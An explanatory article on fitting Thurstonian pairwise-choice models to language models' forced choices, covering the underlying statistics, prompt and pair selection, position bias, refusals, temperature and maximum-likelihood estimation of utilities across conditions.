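# Thurstonian models of pairwise choice: measuring how a language model's preferences change

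## Hidden utilities, noisy choices and repeated questions to one model

A Thurstonian model is a statistical model of choices between two options. It assumes that each option has a hidden value that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the option with the higher value at the time is chosen. The model estimates each option's average value from how often that option is chosen. Psychologists built the first such models in the 1920s to measure things that have no natural unit, like the quality of handwriting. Researchers now fit them to the choices of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often to find out whether a language model's preferences change with circumstances. "Preferences" here means patterns of choices.

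Suppose a researcher asks a language model a few hundred times to pick between outcomes A and B, and it picks A in 70% of trials. The researcher then puts the same choice inside a request to write a news article, and the model picks A in 40% of trials. A and B are called items, the bare question and the news article are two conditions, and a question that requires the model to pick one item is a forced choice. The 30-point drop doesn't show whether A lost appeal or B gained it. It is also a poor measure of the size of the change, because a drop from 99% to 69% is also 30 points but is more than twice as large on Thurstone's scale.

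### From two bell curves to a choice rate

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two weights, or the same two handwriting specimens, several times will not always give the same answer. He supposed that each item sets off a process in the observer, and that this process corresponds to a slightly different point on a scale each time. He left open whether the process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical because the law did not depend on it. This makes the law easier to apply to a machine.

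Thurstone took the landing points to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A normal distribution is defined by its mean, where the curve peaks, and its standard deviation, which measures the curve's width. About 68% of values fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The mean of an item's hidden value is its latent utility, μ, and the standard deviation is its noise, σ. Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing that makes the values normal, and called it "at best an artificial construct". He did not claim to have discovered that the values are normal.

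Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the same set-up to 23 language models choosing among 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. On a given trial, items x and y have the values Ux and Uy, and the model picks x if the difference D = Ux − Uy is positive. To find how often the model picks x, we therefore need to find how often D is positive.

The mean of D is μx − μy. When two quantities vary independently, the variance of their difference (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of their variances. The variances add even though y is subtracted, because a random increase in y moves D just as far as an equal decrease. D therefore has variance σx² + σy² and standard deviation √(σx² + σy²). The difference of two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the mean and standard deviation fully determine D's distribution.

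What remains is the share of that curve lying above zero. Statisticians write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, and because the curve is symmetrical, the share above −z equals the share below z. Zero sits (μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²) standard deviations below the mean of D, and so

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

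If x has utility 1.0 and noise 0.6, and y has utility 0.2 and noise 0.8, the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1 and the choice rate is Φ(0.8), or 79%.

Assuming that the noise in the two items' perceived values is independent removes a term from Thurstone's full law, which allows that noise to be correlated. Thurstone argued that the correlation could be positive, because a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens, or negative, because a judge who has just seen a very fine specimen may mark down the one beside it. A separate correlation for every pair would leave more unknowns than data, so he set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets the correlation to zero and gives every item the same noise variance.

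With equal noise the denominator is σ√2 for every pair, and it makes sense to use that quantity as the yardstick. From here on, one unit of utility is the standard deviation of the difference between two items' values, and the formula shrinks to

P(x over y) = Φ(μx − μy).

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012), a review of the statistical literature, uses this convention in an example where students in Vienna compared six universities for a semester abroad. The estimated utilities were 0.98 for London and 0.56 for Paris, a gap of 0.42, so the model gives London a Φ(0.42) = 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. Of the 303 students, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided evenly also gives London 66%.

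Other authors use σ itself as the unit, as Thurstone did, so their utilities are 1.41 times as large for the same choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits a Case V model to a language model's choices among 500 concepts, fixes σ at 1 and divides each difference in utility by σ√2. Converting between the two units is simple, but a reader who doesn't do it will see a 41% difference in utilities between studies whose results agree.

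| Difference in utility | Choice rate | Same difference with σ = 1 | Same choice rate on the logistic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.83 | 3.76 |

The first half unit of utility difference raises the probability of choosing the preferred option by 19 percentage points, while going from 1 unit to 2 raises it by only 14. This is why the drop from 99% to 69% reflects such a large change in the utility difference.

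The last column shows the Bradley–Terry model, the main alternative. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic one, so the chance of picking i over j is e^θi/(e^θi + e^θj), where θ replaces μ. A difference in θ is then the logarithm of the odds, which some people find easier to interpret. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, point out that Bradley–Terry models underlie many of the methods for training language models on human ratings. For choice rates in the middle of the range, the two models differ mainly in scale, by a factor of about 1.6 or 1.7. They differ more for lopsided pairs, where the logistic curve has fatter tails. A preference shift that appears under only one of the models probably depends on a few pairs with rates near 0% or 100%.

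Case V assumes equal noise for convenience, and Thurstone warned against making that assumption without an experimental test. Mazeika and colleagues let each item have its own σ. This matters when a language model's choices are more consistent for some items than for others, and there are ways to check for this after fitting the utilities.

### One set of weights as the subject

A within-subject comparison puts the same subject through every condition, so stable differences between subjects don't affect the result. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose within every possible pair of 50 outcomes. Each pair appeared ten times in each order under each of five conditions: first as a bare question, and then as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script. Only the writing task varied between conditions,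 and each model made 122,500 choices in total.

In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone wrote that his law applies ideally to a single observer who judges each pair several hundred times, which he called Case I. His study compared 21 nationalities, which make 210 pairs, so 200 judgements of each pair would have meant asking one person 42,000 questions. He instead had each of 239 undergraduates judge every pair once and applied Case V to their pooled answers. The arithmetic is the same for a group as for a single observer, but a 70% choice rate for A in a group may mean that seven people in ten always pick A, while in a single observer it means that the observer's choices vary. A language model that answers the same question repeatedly fits Case I.

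Later work on human judges had to account for correlation between one person's answers. A student who thinks highly of London will tend to pick it over Paris, Milan and Stockholm, so those answers are not independent evidence about students in general. Cattelan reviews the models that deal with this. In the models by Yoshio Takane, and by Ulf Böckenholt and Rung-Ching Tsai, each person has a private set of utilities that affects all of their answers, plus a fresh error for each pair. With equal noise, and leaving the fresh errors aside, two comparisons that share an item have a correlation of 0.5, because the shared item supplies half the variance of each difference. Treating such comparisons as independent leads to wrong estimates of precision.

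Most of this does not apply to a language model if each question is asked in a fresh context, with no text from earlier questions. The weights, the numbers set by training, are identical every time, and there is no fatigue or memory of having picked London a minute ago. Thurstone scattered 21 repeated questions through his forms so that students would not recall their first answers, a precaution that a fresh context makes unnecessary.

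The complication returns when the model can see its earlier answers. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked two models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. These were ratings rather than forced choices, but the lesson applies to both. When each sum came in its own prompt, the ratings rose very slowly with the amount, with a fitted exponent of about 0.16 to 0.20 (an exponent of 1 would mean ratings proportional to the money). When the prompt included the model's previous answers, the exponent rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. The separate runs also diverged, even though they all used the same weights. Some gave nearly proportional ratings, and others jumped almost at once to the extremes. Each run in effect became a slightly different judge, presumably because its early answers influenced the later ones.

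This design has only one subject. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a researcher who collects 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as 1,000 participants, which produces confidence intervals far too narrow for the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) compares the case to one person reading 40 sentences, who supplies 40 observations but is still one person. The thousand completions can give a very precise estimate of one model's choice rate for one pair and one prompt, but they cannot show how language models in general behave. Generalising over items is easier, because a researcher can sample them from a defined population of possible questions.

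Models do differ. Trhlik and colleagues also had five models compare countries on six traits, and tested each pair of writing contexts for a difference in the choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a significant difference in 33 of 60 tests and Llama 3.1 8B in 15. On subjective traits, the direction of bias, towards richer or poorer countries, also varied between models and did not match the developer's home country. Differences between models can also confound a single study if the provider silently changes the weights between the first condition and the second, because the researcher is then comparing two models.

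### Where the noise comes from

A language model's answers vary for fewer reasons than a person's, which change with mood, attention and much else. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely words. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely word, but *A validity-guided workflow* notes that answers can still vary between calls because of rounding in the hardware and changes in the provider's systems. A researcher with access to the probabilities can skip the draw and read the choice rate directly from them, as in *Pre-training interventions*.

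Wording and order, by contrast, have systematic effects. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found that an option's position changed the choice rate in all 17 model configurations with usable data. Lin describes a set of moral dilemmas in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), putting 18 dilemmas into English shifted the choice rates of eight models by about 20 percentage points on average. Each of these effects is a constant bias for a given prompt. It becomes noise only when the researcher varies the prompts and pools the answers, as Chawla and colleagues did with four wordings, both orders and random labels.

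σ therefore depends partly on the study's design. A researcher who uses one wording at a low temperature will estimate a small σ, and one who pools ten wordings will probably estimate a larger one, even if the model's weights are the same. The mix of wordings and orders has to stay the same across conditions, or a change in the mix will look like a change in the model.

Trhlik and colleagues compared this variation with the effect of a real change in condition on Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing gave a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150, which is about what chance alone would give at the usual 5% threshold. Changing the writing context gave a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests.

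### Utility, noise and rank

An item's utility, the noise and the ranking can all change between two conditions, but they need not all change together. For example, three items A, B and C might have utilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0 in the first condition.

| Second condition | A over B | B over C | A over C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 69% | 69% | 84% | A, B, C |
| A rises to 1.5 | 84% | 69% | 93% | A, B, C |
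| A falls to 0.25 | 40% | 69% | 60% | B, A, C |
| All noise doubles | 60% | 60% | 69% | A, B, C |

When A's utility rises by half a unit, its choice rates change a good deal but the ranking stays the same. When A's utility falls by three quarters of a unit, A drops below B in the ranking. A small fall can also cause a rank shift if two items start close together, so counting rank shifts is a bad way to measure how much preferences have changed.

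Doubling the noise pulls every rate towards 50% but leaves the order unchanged. Choices carry information only about the ratio of a utility difference to the noise, so someone who fits the last row with the unit held fixed will get utilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0, as if all the model's preferences had become half as strong. This is a scale change, and we can't tell from the choices alone whether the preferences weakened or the noise grew. Thurstone met this problem in 1928. He thought that a group whose nationality scale had half the spread of another's would be the more tolerant one, but it might equally have been the more careless one. *Pre-training interventions* reports a more neutral quantity, decisiveness, which averages |2P − 1| over all pairs and runs from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for perfect consistency. In the table, it falls from 0.48 to 0.26 when the noise doubles.

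Noise can also differ between items. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone drew three specimens with increasingly wide bell curves. One gap between neighboring specimens was 50% larger than the other, but both gave a choice rate of 71%.

The opening example still shows that the preference between A and B reversed, provided the two rates are accurate and free of position effects. A rate of 70% corresponds to a utility difference of 0.52 in A's favour, and 40% to one of 0.25 in B's favour, so the difference moved by 0.78 units. A rough doubling of the noise could have lowered the rate from 70% to 60%, but no increase could have taken it below 50%, because noise divides the utility difference and cannot reverse its sign.

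If a model starts choosing A over B less often, that pair alone cannot show whether A's utility fell or B's rose. Adding the same number to every utility does not change any choice rate, and Cattelan notes that two people can give identical answers even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Trhlik and colleagues deal with this by fixing the utility of "no change" at zero in every context. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits a separate Thurstonian model to each of seven personas of one language model and rescales each persona's utilities to a common mean and spread before comparing them. This removes the arbitrary scale as well as the arbitrary zero, but it would also hide the change if a persona came to care less about everything.

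## Collecting the pairwise choices

The data for a Thurstonian model are a list of choices, each recorded with the two items the language model saw, their order and the condition. To collect these data, a researcher writes the items and a prompt that requires a choice between two of them, shows each pair in both orders, repeats every prompt several times, and records when the language model declines to choose. Any of these steps can produce a difference between conditions that is unrelated to preferences.

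### Items and prompts

Mazeika and colleagues phrased each of their 500 items as a short statement about the world, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, started with 48 teaching principles that a panel of experts had rated and turned each into three classroom scenarios: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it.

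Sets with such a wide range probably contain many pairs where the model almost always picks the same item. If the model picks x over y in 20 trials out of 20, the researcher learns that the difference in utility is large but not how large. Most of the useful information comes from pairs where the model sometimes picks one item and sometimes the other, so every item needs a few others close to it in utility.

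An item also has to mean the same thing in every condition. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the video script, unlike the other writing tasks, requires the model to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it. In that setting, "You receive $500,000" could refer to the user rather than the model. The item's utility might then change only because "you" refers to someone else.

Most of this work uses or adapts a prompt from Mazeika and colleagues. The prompt introduces two options as observations about the state of the world, followed by the question, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The options come next, labelled A and B, and the last line is an instruction to respond with only "A" or "B". Autenrieth used a shorter version of the question with GPT-5.1.

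Mazeika and colleagues also tried other wordings of the question and other labels, such as Red and Blue. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across the versions. But multiplying all the utility differences by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation, so the versions could still differ in scale. The mix of wordings therefore still has to stay constant.

To create their conditions, Trhlik and colleagues added one line above the question to name the writing task and another below the options to tell the model to reason within that task. The model could then write up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving its choice on the last line. They argued that a model limited to a single letter has no chance to engage with the task. When they repeated the utility study on one model with single-token answers, the patterns were similar but the effects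 were smaller. The answer format therefore affects the size of the measured change, so a study that allowed reasoning in only one condition could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the condition.

### Ten samples, or one look at the probabilities

Mazeika and colleagues ran most prompts ten times at temperature 1, giving 20 answers per pair across the two orders. That gives only a rough choice rate for a single pair. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, or 0.28 units of utility. The fitted utilities are much more precise because each item appears in many pairs.

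At temperature 1, the software draws each answer with the probability that the model computed for it. Lower temperatures exaggerate preferences. With single-letter answers, a 70% preference for x becomes 84% at temperature 0.5, which nearly doubles the apparent utility difference from 0.52 to 1.01. At temperature 0, the preference becomes 100%. Mazeika and colleagues found correlations above 0.99 between the utilities they estimated at different temperatures, and GPT-4o's utilities depended more on the number of samples than on temperature. Stretching a scale doesn't change a correlation, so temperature could still have stretched the utilities. Two conditions therefore need the same temperature to be comparable, even if the rankings barely depend on it.

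The alternative is to compute the choice rate from the model's token probabilities, as *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* does. The rate for a prompt is the probability of the token "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". This takes one call per prompt instead of ten and leaves no sampling error for that prompt.

The two answer tokens may hold only a small share of the total probability, and the ratio then describes answers that the model would almost never give. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* reports a test for this problem on questions of belief, such as whether a made-up drug is real or fictional. For four of seven question wordings on one model, and five of seven on another, the two expected answers together had a median probability below 5%. The researchers then sampled eight replies to each question and had another language model classify them.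 Across 72 combinations of model, training and type of entity, the results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.974, although the sampled replies usually separated real things from unreal ones more sharply.

That result is reassuring, but it concerns beliefs, so it would be wise to repeat the check on preference questions in each condition. A model in the middle of a Reddit post may well begin its reply with something other than a letter. The shortcut also works poorly when the model reasons before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning, so a single reading of the probability covers only one line of reasoning, and the researcher still has to sample.

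### Which pairs to ask about

A set of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of queries needed to ask about every pair grows roughly as n².

| Design | Items | Possible pairs | Pairs asked | Answers per pair | Choices per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | 50 | 1,225 | all | 20 | 24,500 |
| Autenrieth | 144 | 10,296 | all | 10 | 102,960 |
| *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* | 500 | 124,750 | 12,500 | one probability reading | 12,500 |
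| Every pair of 500 items | 500 | 124,750 | all | 20 | 2,495,000 |

With 50 items, it is practical to ask about every pair, which takes 122,500 choices per model across all five conditions. The same design with 500 items would need about 12.5 million. Chawla and colleagues also kept to 50 items per task, which let them cover every pair.

Researchers with larger sets of items have to choose which pairs to ask about, and they usually favor pairs that look closely matched. In a Thurstonian model, an answer about two items that lie 2 units apart carries about a fifth as much information about their difference as an answer about two equal items. At 3 units it carries about a fortieth, because the language model almost always picks the favorite and its answer is easy to predict.

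Mazeika and colleagues put this into practice with an adaptive algorithm:

1. Give every item the same number of randomly chosen partners, ask about those pairs and fit a first set of utilities.
2. For every pair not yet asked about, calculate the gap between the two fitted utilities and the number of comparisons that the two items have already had between them.
3. Keep the pairs that fall in the lowest few percent on both measures, and loosen the two cut-offs if too few pairs qualify.
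4. Draw a batch at random from the pairs that remain. If the batch is still too small, fill it with random pairs.
5. Ask about the batch, add the answers to the data, refit the utilities and return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

The count of earlier comparisons keeps the algorithm from using all its queries on a few items with similar utilities. In tests, the procedure gave more accurate utilities than random selection with the same number of queries. An optional last step adds predicted answers for unqueried pairs where the fitted model gives one answer a high probability, then refits the model. A study of preference change should skip this step, because the predicted answers only repeat what the fit already implies and make it look better supported than it is.

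Looking for close pairs works better in some cases than in others. In *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, Webb and Picinali (2025) simulated listeners who compared up to 32 sounds with known quality scores and sometimes made accidental errors. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than random pairing. A Bayesian method, which calculates how much information each possible comparison would add, generally recovered the scores best. But when the answers were very noisy, simpler methods that just pair items with similar scores could do better, probably because the noise made the Bayesian method's calculations less accurate. Mazeika and colleagues' algorithm resembles these simpler methods, but it was not among the six methods they tested.

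When a study has two conditions, adaptive selection gives them different sets of pairs, because the answers in each condition determine which pairs come next. This is a problem when no single scale can reproduce the choices, because the estimated utilities then depend on which pairs the researcher asked about. Chawla and colleagues found such choices in nearly all the cases they tested. If a single scale described the choices perfectly, the different pairs would only make the estimates somewhat less precise.

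Suppose that in both conditions the model picks A over B, B over C, and A over C, each in 69% of trials. A 69% rate corresponds to a gap of half a unit. If the first condition includes only the pairs A–B and B–C, the two gaps add up and the fit places A 1.0 unit above C. If the second includes only A–C and B–C, the fit places A 0.5 units above C. A then seems to have lost half a unit relative to C, even though the choice rates are the same in both conditions.

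The remedy is to use the same list of pairs in every condition. With a large item set, a researcher can run the adaptive algorithm once in each condition as a pilot, merge the resulting lists, and then collect new choices for every pair on the merged list in all conditions. Merging matters because a pair that is close in one condition may be lopsided in another. A common list also lets the researcher compare raw choice rates pair by pair, without a utility model. Alternating between conditions during collection also helps, so that any unannounced update by the provider affects all conditions alike.

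### Position effects

Language models often favor an option because of where it appears. Mazeika and colleagues found that, on pairs where the model had no strong preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" while Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B". To correct for this, they normally ask about each pair in both orders and average the two choice rates. A model that always answers "A" picks x every time in one order and y every time in the other, so its average choice rate for x is 50%.

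They argue that this average is meaningful as well as convenient, because always picking "A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and answers "A" in both orders. It picks the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. So GPT-4o does respond to the options, and position determines its answer only when the two are close in value. They also report that, across many models, averaging over the two orders made the utilities markedly better at predicting choices held out of the fit.

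Both findings could also arise if the favored position simply adds a fixed bonus to the utility of whichever item appears there. The bonus would outweigh the small gap in utility between $3,000 and a car, but not the larger gaps between the car and $1,000 or $10,000. Averaging would still improve the predictions, because a model without a position term cannot otherwise account for the bonus.

If an "always A" answer expresses indifference, $3,000 and the car are worth the same to GPT-4o. If it reflects a fixed bonus, GPT-4o may prefer one of them by a margin too small to overcome the bonus. Varying the sum in small steps would help to distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at $2,500, $3,000 and $3,500, it could hardly be indifferent in all three cases, since it presumably prefers more money to less.

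Autenrieth interpreted order-dependent answers as indifference and let them average out to about 50–50. This may have little effect on a ranking within one condition, but it can badly distort an estimate of change, because the strength of the position effect may differ between conditions.

Take a pair in which x has a true advantage of 0.80, and suppose that the first position adds a bonus to whichever item is there:

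| Position effect | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Average | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79% | 79% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 62% | 76% | 0.71 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 42% | 69% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 24% | 62% | 0.29 |

Averaging the choice rates from both orders stops a position effect from favoring one item over the other, but it still pulls the rates towards 50%. If the model prefers x by 0.80 in both conditions, and the position effect is absent in the first and 1.5 in the second, the averaged rate of choosing x falls from 79% to 62%. The rate falls because the bell curve flattens out in its tails, so the position effect adds only 20 percentage points when x comes first but subtracts 55 when x comes second. Someone who converts the averaged rates into utilities will report that the preference for x shrank from 0.80 to 0.29, although no utility changed.

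Rescaling the utilities afterwards doesn't fully correct this, because small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. A position effect of 1.5 reduces a true difference of 0.80 to 37% of its size, but a true difference of 2.00 only to 51%.

Some evidence suggests that the problem arises in practice. In their study of country preferences, Trhlik and colleagues matched each answer with one given when the countries were listed in reverse order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same country in about 92% of these matched trials when asked the bare question, but in only 72% when writing a Reddit post. Some of the extra disagreement may be noise, since two answers to a nearly even choice often differ even when the order stays the same.

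They dropped the inconsistent trials before testing for differences between contexts. That filter is poorly suited to estimating the size of a preference because it overstates it, whereas averaging understates it. With a true difference of 0.80 and no position effect, the remaining trials favor x 93% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 1.50. With a position effect of 1.5, they favor x 97% of the time, which corresponds to 1.84. The apparent preference therefore grows with the position effect, again without any change in utility.

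A better solution is to keep the two orders separate and give the position effect its own term, β, in the formula:

P(x over y, x shown first) = Φ(μx − μy + β)

P(x over y, x shown second) = Φ(μx − μy − β).

The two rates then determine both quantities. In the last row of the table, the unrounded rates of 98.9% and 24.2% correspond to 2.3 and −0.7 on the bell curve. Half their sum is 0.80, the true difference in utility, and half the gap between them is 1.5, the position effect. The averaged rate of 62% can't separate the two, because it fits a difference of 0.29 with no position effect just as well. The researcher therefore has to record the order of the options in every trial.

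Each condition needs its own β. If both conditions share one value, the fit can account for a change in the position effect only by changing the utilities, which is the error β is meant to prevent.

The position term has limits. When the model answers "A" every time in both orders, the pair shows only that the position effect is larger than the difference in utility, so that difference has to be estimated from other pairs. A single β also assumes that position matters equally for all pairs. If models use position to express indifference, its effect should be stronger for pairs with similar utilities than a fixed β predicts, and this will show in the errors of the fit. In the standard prompt, the first option is always called A, so a preference for the letter can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position. Random labels, like those of Chawla and colleagues, can separate the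 two.

### Refusals

The standard prompt allows only A or B as an answer. Trhlik and colleagues also used a system message (a standing instruction placed before the question) that told the model never to refuse or declare a tie. Models don't always comply. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases, or say that they are picking at random.

Dropping the refusals biases the results unless they are unrelated to what the model would otherwise have chosen. Suppose the model would pick x, a sensitive option, over y in 70 of 100 trials. When asked the bare question, it always answers. When the question appears in a news article, it refuses in half of the trials where it would have picked x. That leaves 35 choices of x and 30 of y, a rate of 54%, and the apparent difference in utility falls from 0.52 to 0.10. Asking again until the model gives a valid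 answer has the same effect as dropping the refusals. Counting each refusal as half a vote for each item gives 52.5%, which is no better.

The treatment of unclear answers can change the size of a measured difference considerably, even when its direction stays the same. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* compared two ways of training a model on invented documents and measured how much more often one version treated made-up things as real. Only 32% of that version's replies about made-up things were clear enough to classify, against 71% for the other. The gap between the versions was 60 percentage points when the researchers discarded unclear replies, 44 when they counted them as denials, and 25 when they counted each as half.

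Random picking needs a different correction. Chawla and colleagues assume that the model picks at random, with equal odds, in a share α of trials and follows its preferences in the rest. The Thurstonian choice rate is then α/2 + (1 − α)Φ(μx − μy). With α at 30%, a true difference of 0.80 produces a choice rate of 70%, which looks like a difference of 0.53 if random picking is ignored. An increase in random picking between conditions can therefore look like weaker preferences. Pairs with a large difference in utility help to reveal random picking, because with α at 30% the choice rate cannot rise above 85%, however large the difference. Each condition needs its own α, as with the position effect.

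A researcher can at least bound the effect of outright refusals by counting all of them first as choices of x and then as choices of y. In the news article example, this puts the rate of choosing x between 35% and 70%. The upper end equals the rate for the bare question, so those data can't establish that the preference changed. They do establish that the model refuses more often in news articles, and the refusal rate is worth reporting in its own right for each item and condition.

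## Fitting the utilities and checking the fit

Chawla and colleagues count the choices in a square table with a row and a column for every item, adding one to the cell in row x and column y each time the language model picks x over y. Fitting a Thurstonian model means finding the utilities that best account for these counts.

### The likelihood of a table of counts

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the utilities that make the observed counts most probable. Suppose the language model picks A over B in 14 of 20 trials. The probability of exactly 14 wins for A would be 3.7% if the two items had equal utilities, 19% if A led by 0.52 units, and 5.5% if A led by 1 unit. The best estimate of A's lead from this pair alone is 0.52 units, because that lead predicts the observed choice rate of 70%.

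For a whole table, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, which treats the answers as independent. Let w_xy be the number of times the language model picked x over y. With equal noise, and leaving out a constant that doesn't depend on the utilities, the likelihood is

L(μ) = ∏ Φ(μx − μy)^w_xy.

The product runs over every ordered pair of items, so each pair contributes once for the wins of x and once for the wins of y. With thousands of answers the result is too small for a computer to store, so programs maximize its logarithm, which has its peak at the same utilities:

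ℓ(μ) = Σ w_xy log Φ(μx − μy).

*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) gives the log-likelihood in this form for normal noise and several other noise distributions.

With equal noise, ℓ has only one peak, so a program that keeps moving uphill will find it. Standard regression software can also fit the model because, as Webb and Picinali point out, the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models are both generalized linear models, which extend ordinary regression to outcomes such as yes or no. For the Thurstone model, the researcher runs a probit regression with one row per trial. The item shown first gets a +1, the item shown second gets a −1, and the outcome is whether the language model picked the first. The coefficients are the utilities, and the intercept is the position effect, β.

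Autenrieth instead adjusted the utilities and noise levels to minimize the discrepancy between predicted and observed choice rates. The choice of measure matters most for lopsided pairs. Under squared error, predicting 55% when the observed rate is 50% is exactly as bad as predicting 99% when the observed rate is 94%. Under the likelihood, the second error is about twelve times worse, because a prediction of 99% implies one loss in a hundred and six occurred.

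### Fixing the zero and the unit

Adding the same number to every utility changes no choice rate, so no single set of utilities fits best until the researcher chooses a zero. Vojnović and Yun make the utilities sum to zero, while Cattelan sets one item, the university in Stockholm, to zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a general rule for the Bradley–Terry model that also applies here. The researcher may set any weighted sum of the utilities to zero, as long as the weights don't add up to zero. The restriction μA − μB = 0 breaks this rule because its weights are 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both utilities leaves it true, so it doesn't fix the zero. It also forces A and B to be equally attractive, which is a claim about preferences.

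The choice of zero affects how to read the standard errors, though not the predicted choices. In Cattelan's example, St. Gallen has a utility of 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. These are standard errors for each university's difference from Stockholm, whose utility is set to zero. A reader who combined them as if they were independent would get a standard error of 0.062 for the difference between St. Gallen and Milan, which is too large because both estimates share the uncertainty about Stockholm. The correct standard error is about 0.043, which puts the difference 2.0 standard errors from zero instead of 1.4. Cattelan suggests publishing quasi-standard errors, which are adjusted so that readers can combine them for any two items as if they were independent.

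The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves every choice rate the same. If all items share one σ, the researcher sets the unit by fixing it, for example at about 0.71, so that every difference has a standard deviation of 1. If each item has its own σ, it is still enough to fix one quantity, for example the average variance or the σ of one item.

Raw utilities are hard to compare between studies. The utilities of Mazeika and colleagues lie roughly between −3 and 3, while Autenrieth's for GPT-5.1 run from −9.65 to 6.62. Both studies gave each item its own σ, so the wider range doesn't show that GPT-5.1 has stronger preferences and might only reflect a different unit.

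### Three items by hand

Suppose a language model makes 20 choices for each pair among A, B and C. The z-score of a choice rate is the utility difference that would produce exactly that rate.

| Pair | Wins in 20 | Choice rate | z-score | Fitted difference | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 | 70% | 0.524 | 0.57 | 71% |
| B over C | 13 | 65% | 0.385 | 0.43 | 67% |
| A over C | 17 | 85% | 1.036 | 0.99 | 84% |

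No set of utilities reproduces all three z-scores. The first two put A above C by 0.524 + 0.385 = 0.909, but the direct comparison puts A ahead by 1.036. Least squares picks the utilities that make the sum of the squared errors in the z-scores as small as possible. When every pair has been compared and the utilities sum to zero, each item's utility is the sum of its z-scores divided by the number of items:

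A = (0.524 + 1.036)/3 = 0.520

B = (−0.524 + 0.385)/3 = −0.046

C = (−1.036 − 0.385)/3 = −0.474.

The fit now spreads the discrepancy of 0.127 equally over the three pairs, so each fitted difference is 0.042 away from the observed one. This is no reason to doubt the model, because with 20 choices per pair the discrepancy has a standard error of 0.54, and chance alone would often produce a larger one.

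Maximum likelihood gives slightly different utilities, 0.516, −0.047 and −0.469, which predict rates of 71%, 66% and 84%. A z-score is less precise when the choice rate is far from 50%, and its standard error here is 0.34 for the A–C pair and 0.29 for the other two. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the A–C comparison less weight and fits its z-score less closely.

The two methods differ more when the model almost always picks the same item in some pairs. A rate of 100% has an infinite z-score, so least squares can't use it without adjustment. Maximum likelihood can, provided that the other comparisons keep the estimated gap between the two items' utilities finite.

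### One noise level or many

A separate σ for each item allows for items whose appeal varies more from one choice to the next, perhaps because their descriptions are vague or the language model is sensitive to small changes in wording.

Suppose three items have utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and the middle one is X. If all three have a σ of 0.71, the top item beats X in 84% of trials, X beats the bottom item in 84%, and the top item beats the bottom item in 98%. If X's σ is 2 instead, the two rates involving X drop to 68%, but the third stays at 98%. An equal-noise model can't reproduce this pattern, because two rates of 68% imply a total distance of only 0.94 units between top and bottom, while a rate of 98% requires 2. Fitting a single σ would therefore make X look too close to both of its neighbors, or the neighbors too close to each other.

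Estimating a separate noise level for each item takes a lot of data. In the example with A, B and C, an equal-noise model has two free parameters to fit three choice rates, which leaves one degree of freedom to check the fit. A model with separate noise levels has four free parameters, so many different sets of values could fit the three rates equally well. With n items, this model has 2n − 2 free parameters to fit n(n − 1)/2 choice rates, so the rates outnumber the parameters only when there are at least five items.

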